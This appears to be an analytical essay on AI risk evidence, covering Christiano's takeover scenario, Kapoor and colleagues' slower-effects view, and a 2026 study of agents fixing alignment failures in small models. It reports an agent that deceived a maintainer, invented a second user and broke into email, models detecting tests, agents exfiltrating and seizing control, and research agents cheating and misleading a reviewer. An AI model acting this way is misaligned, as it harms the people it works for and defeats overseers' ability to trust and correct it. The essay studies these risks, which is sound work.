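As evidence, Christiano used an incident from a test of Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the project's human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done, invented a second user to argue for the change, and broke into the maintainer's email. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) uses the Hugging Face attack similarly, describing Christiano's scenario as a vastly larger version of it, in which a swarm of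 agents seizes the company that made it and copies itself out.

These incidents show that agents sometimes deceive people and break into systems to finish a task. The takeover scenario requires such behaviour, which sceptics used to doubt. It also requires much more capable agents, with aims that last longer than one test. But the motive might not have to change much. If training rewards high scores, a far more capable system could have a reason to take control of whatever determines its score.

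Christiano also warned that models can detect when someone is testing them (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). This makes a model's test results a less reliable guide to its successors' behaviour, and even to its own behaviour outside the test.

#### The case for slower effects

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society but doubt that it will do so as abruptly as many AI executives predict. They think how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than the models' abilities will. A new drug still has to go through clinical trials, for example, however fast a model designs it. Their position grew out of the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 against treating AI like a separate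 species.

They take the automation of AI research seriously and want to measure it. But they see models improving very fast at tasks where a computer can check the answer, with a widening gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the results.

Kapoor and colleagues largely reject the idea that today's models matter mainly as a preview of superintelligence. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so one company's filters cannot be the whole defence. They want to make society more resilient, which in cybersecurity might mean fixing flaws faster and recovering quickly from attacks. On this view, current models are a concern in themselves, but much of the protection should come from outside the companies that make them.

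Kapoor and colleagues disagree with Christiano about how quickly better models would lead to control over the world. METR's estimate that Anthropic's research pace has doubled supports Christiano's expectation of rapid progress. The rejected papers support Kapoor and colleagues, but less than they might seem to, because the agents had to do the research on their own. A company's research can speed up a great deal while people still choose the questions.

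Their point about institutions is also stronger for beneficial uses than for hostile ones, because a hospital has to wait for a regulator's approval and an AI system that breaks into computers does not. Such a system still has to get past existing defences, and nobody has good evidence on how well a superintelligent system would do that. Christiano's coin flip is a well-informed expert's judgment rather than a measurement. It deserves weight, but it is much less certain than the evidence that Astra can attack hardened software.

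Kapoor's group and Christiano support some of the same work for different reasons. According to Patel's summary, Christiano urges companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Better security would also keep criminals from copying today's models, whether or not superintelligence is close.

### What changes in practice

If a model is only a proxy, an accident mainly helps show whether a more capable model would do something similar. If the model is itself an object of concern, the accident is also primary evidence about a present danger, and investigators need to know what the model reached, how long it took anyone to notice, and whether it could happen again tomorrow. Field does not report whether the maintainer in the GitHub incident was a real person. That hardly matters for Christiano's argument about future systems, but it matters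 a lot for judging what Claude has already done to people.

Developers have to show that safeguards work on the model they protect, because results for one model can be badly wrong for another. OpenAI therefore has to show that its filters work on Astra, though nobody has to show this for a harmless model organism. Astra refused far more of the most severe biology prompts than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but the next model could do worse, and a company that relied on the old result would not find out until people had started using the new model.

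Experiments also become risky, because testers who switch off a model's safeguards create the most dangerous version of it. Companies then need to properly isolate the model, have staff watch the test who can stop it, and strictly control who handles the model. Skipping the test would also be risky, because the company would know less about a model it was about to release.

This complicates the frontier-access argument. In 2023, Anthropic could treat access to powerful models mostly as something safety researchers needed. By 2026, wider access to a helpful-only version of such a model would also create more chances for theft, accidents and misuse. Independent researchers may find access harder to get, even though they are best placed to check the companies' claims.

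### What small models can still show

One way around this problem is to build better proxies. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes that any company releasing a frontier model should also publish a much smaller one trained with the same data and objectives. Outsiders could look for problems in the small model, and the company could apply their findings to the large one. The paper cites research in which safety methods designed on smaller models carried over to larger ones.

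An August 2026 experiment gives the idea some support. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The behaviours included deception, flattery, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks.

For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them. Each attempt had about half an hour on one chip. The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks but not the test questions. They could not use a stronger model to produce training data. A method failed if it made the small model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

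Chen and colleagues rated each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero overall. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap, for flattery, to 96%, for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). The best method for deception closed 82%. For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

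The agents' best methods also outscored the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers, but the comparison favored the agents. The humans had up to eight hours to submit an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

The most important result for the value of proxies is that the methods kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is real evidence that researchers can find a fix on a small model and use it on a bigger one. But the largest model tested had only 14 billion parameters, so the tests provide little evidence about whether the fixes would work on a frontier model.

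Chen and colleagues also ran a trial on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is impressive and is the study's best evidence about improving a frontier model, but it does not test proxies, because Sonnet 5 searched for fixes by experimenting on the Opus model itself.

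Researchers also already knew how to measure all ten behaviours. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new at the frontier, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Others may appear only when an agent works for days. A 2-billion-parameter model, for example, would probably never have organised an attack through a message board, as OpenAI's agents did. Anthropic's summary, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, adds that the company did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

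*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, disputes the broader hope that alignment research will speed up in step with the risks as models become more capable. The August study doesn't settle this, because its agents could check every idea against a score within the hour, and much of alignment research has no such score.

Small models will probably remain useful even if the frontier moves far ahead, because experiments on them need little computing power and are fairly safe. If AI agents come to do most safety research, computing power may limit that research more than labour does. The agents would then have reason to do as much as possible on small models before trying anything on a large one. Developers would still have to confirm the results on the model they meant to release.

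The agents that do this research need watching too. Chen and colleagues found that 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%) involved cheating. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan. None of the cheating produced a method that the study reported, and the agents made little effort to hide it. The small models in this experiment were proxies, but Claude Opus 4.8 was doing the kind of work in which sabotage could matter. An agent that cheated more skilfully while training its company's next model could leave that model less safe than its test scores suggested.
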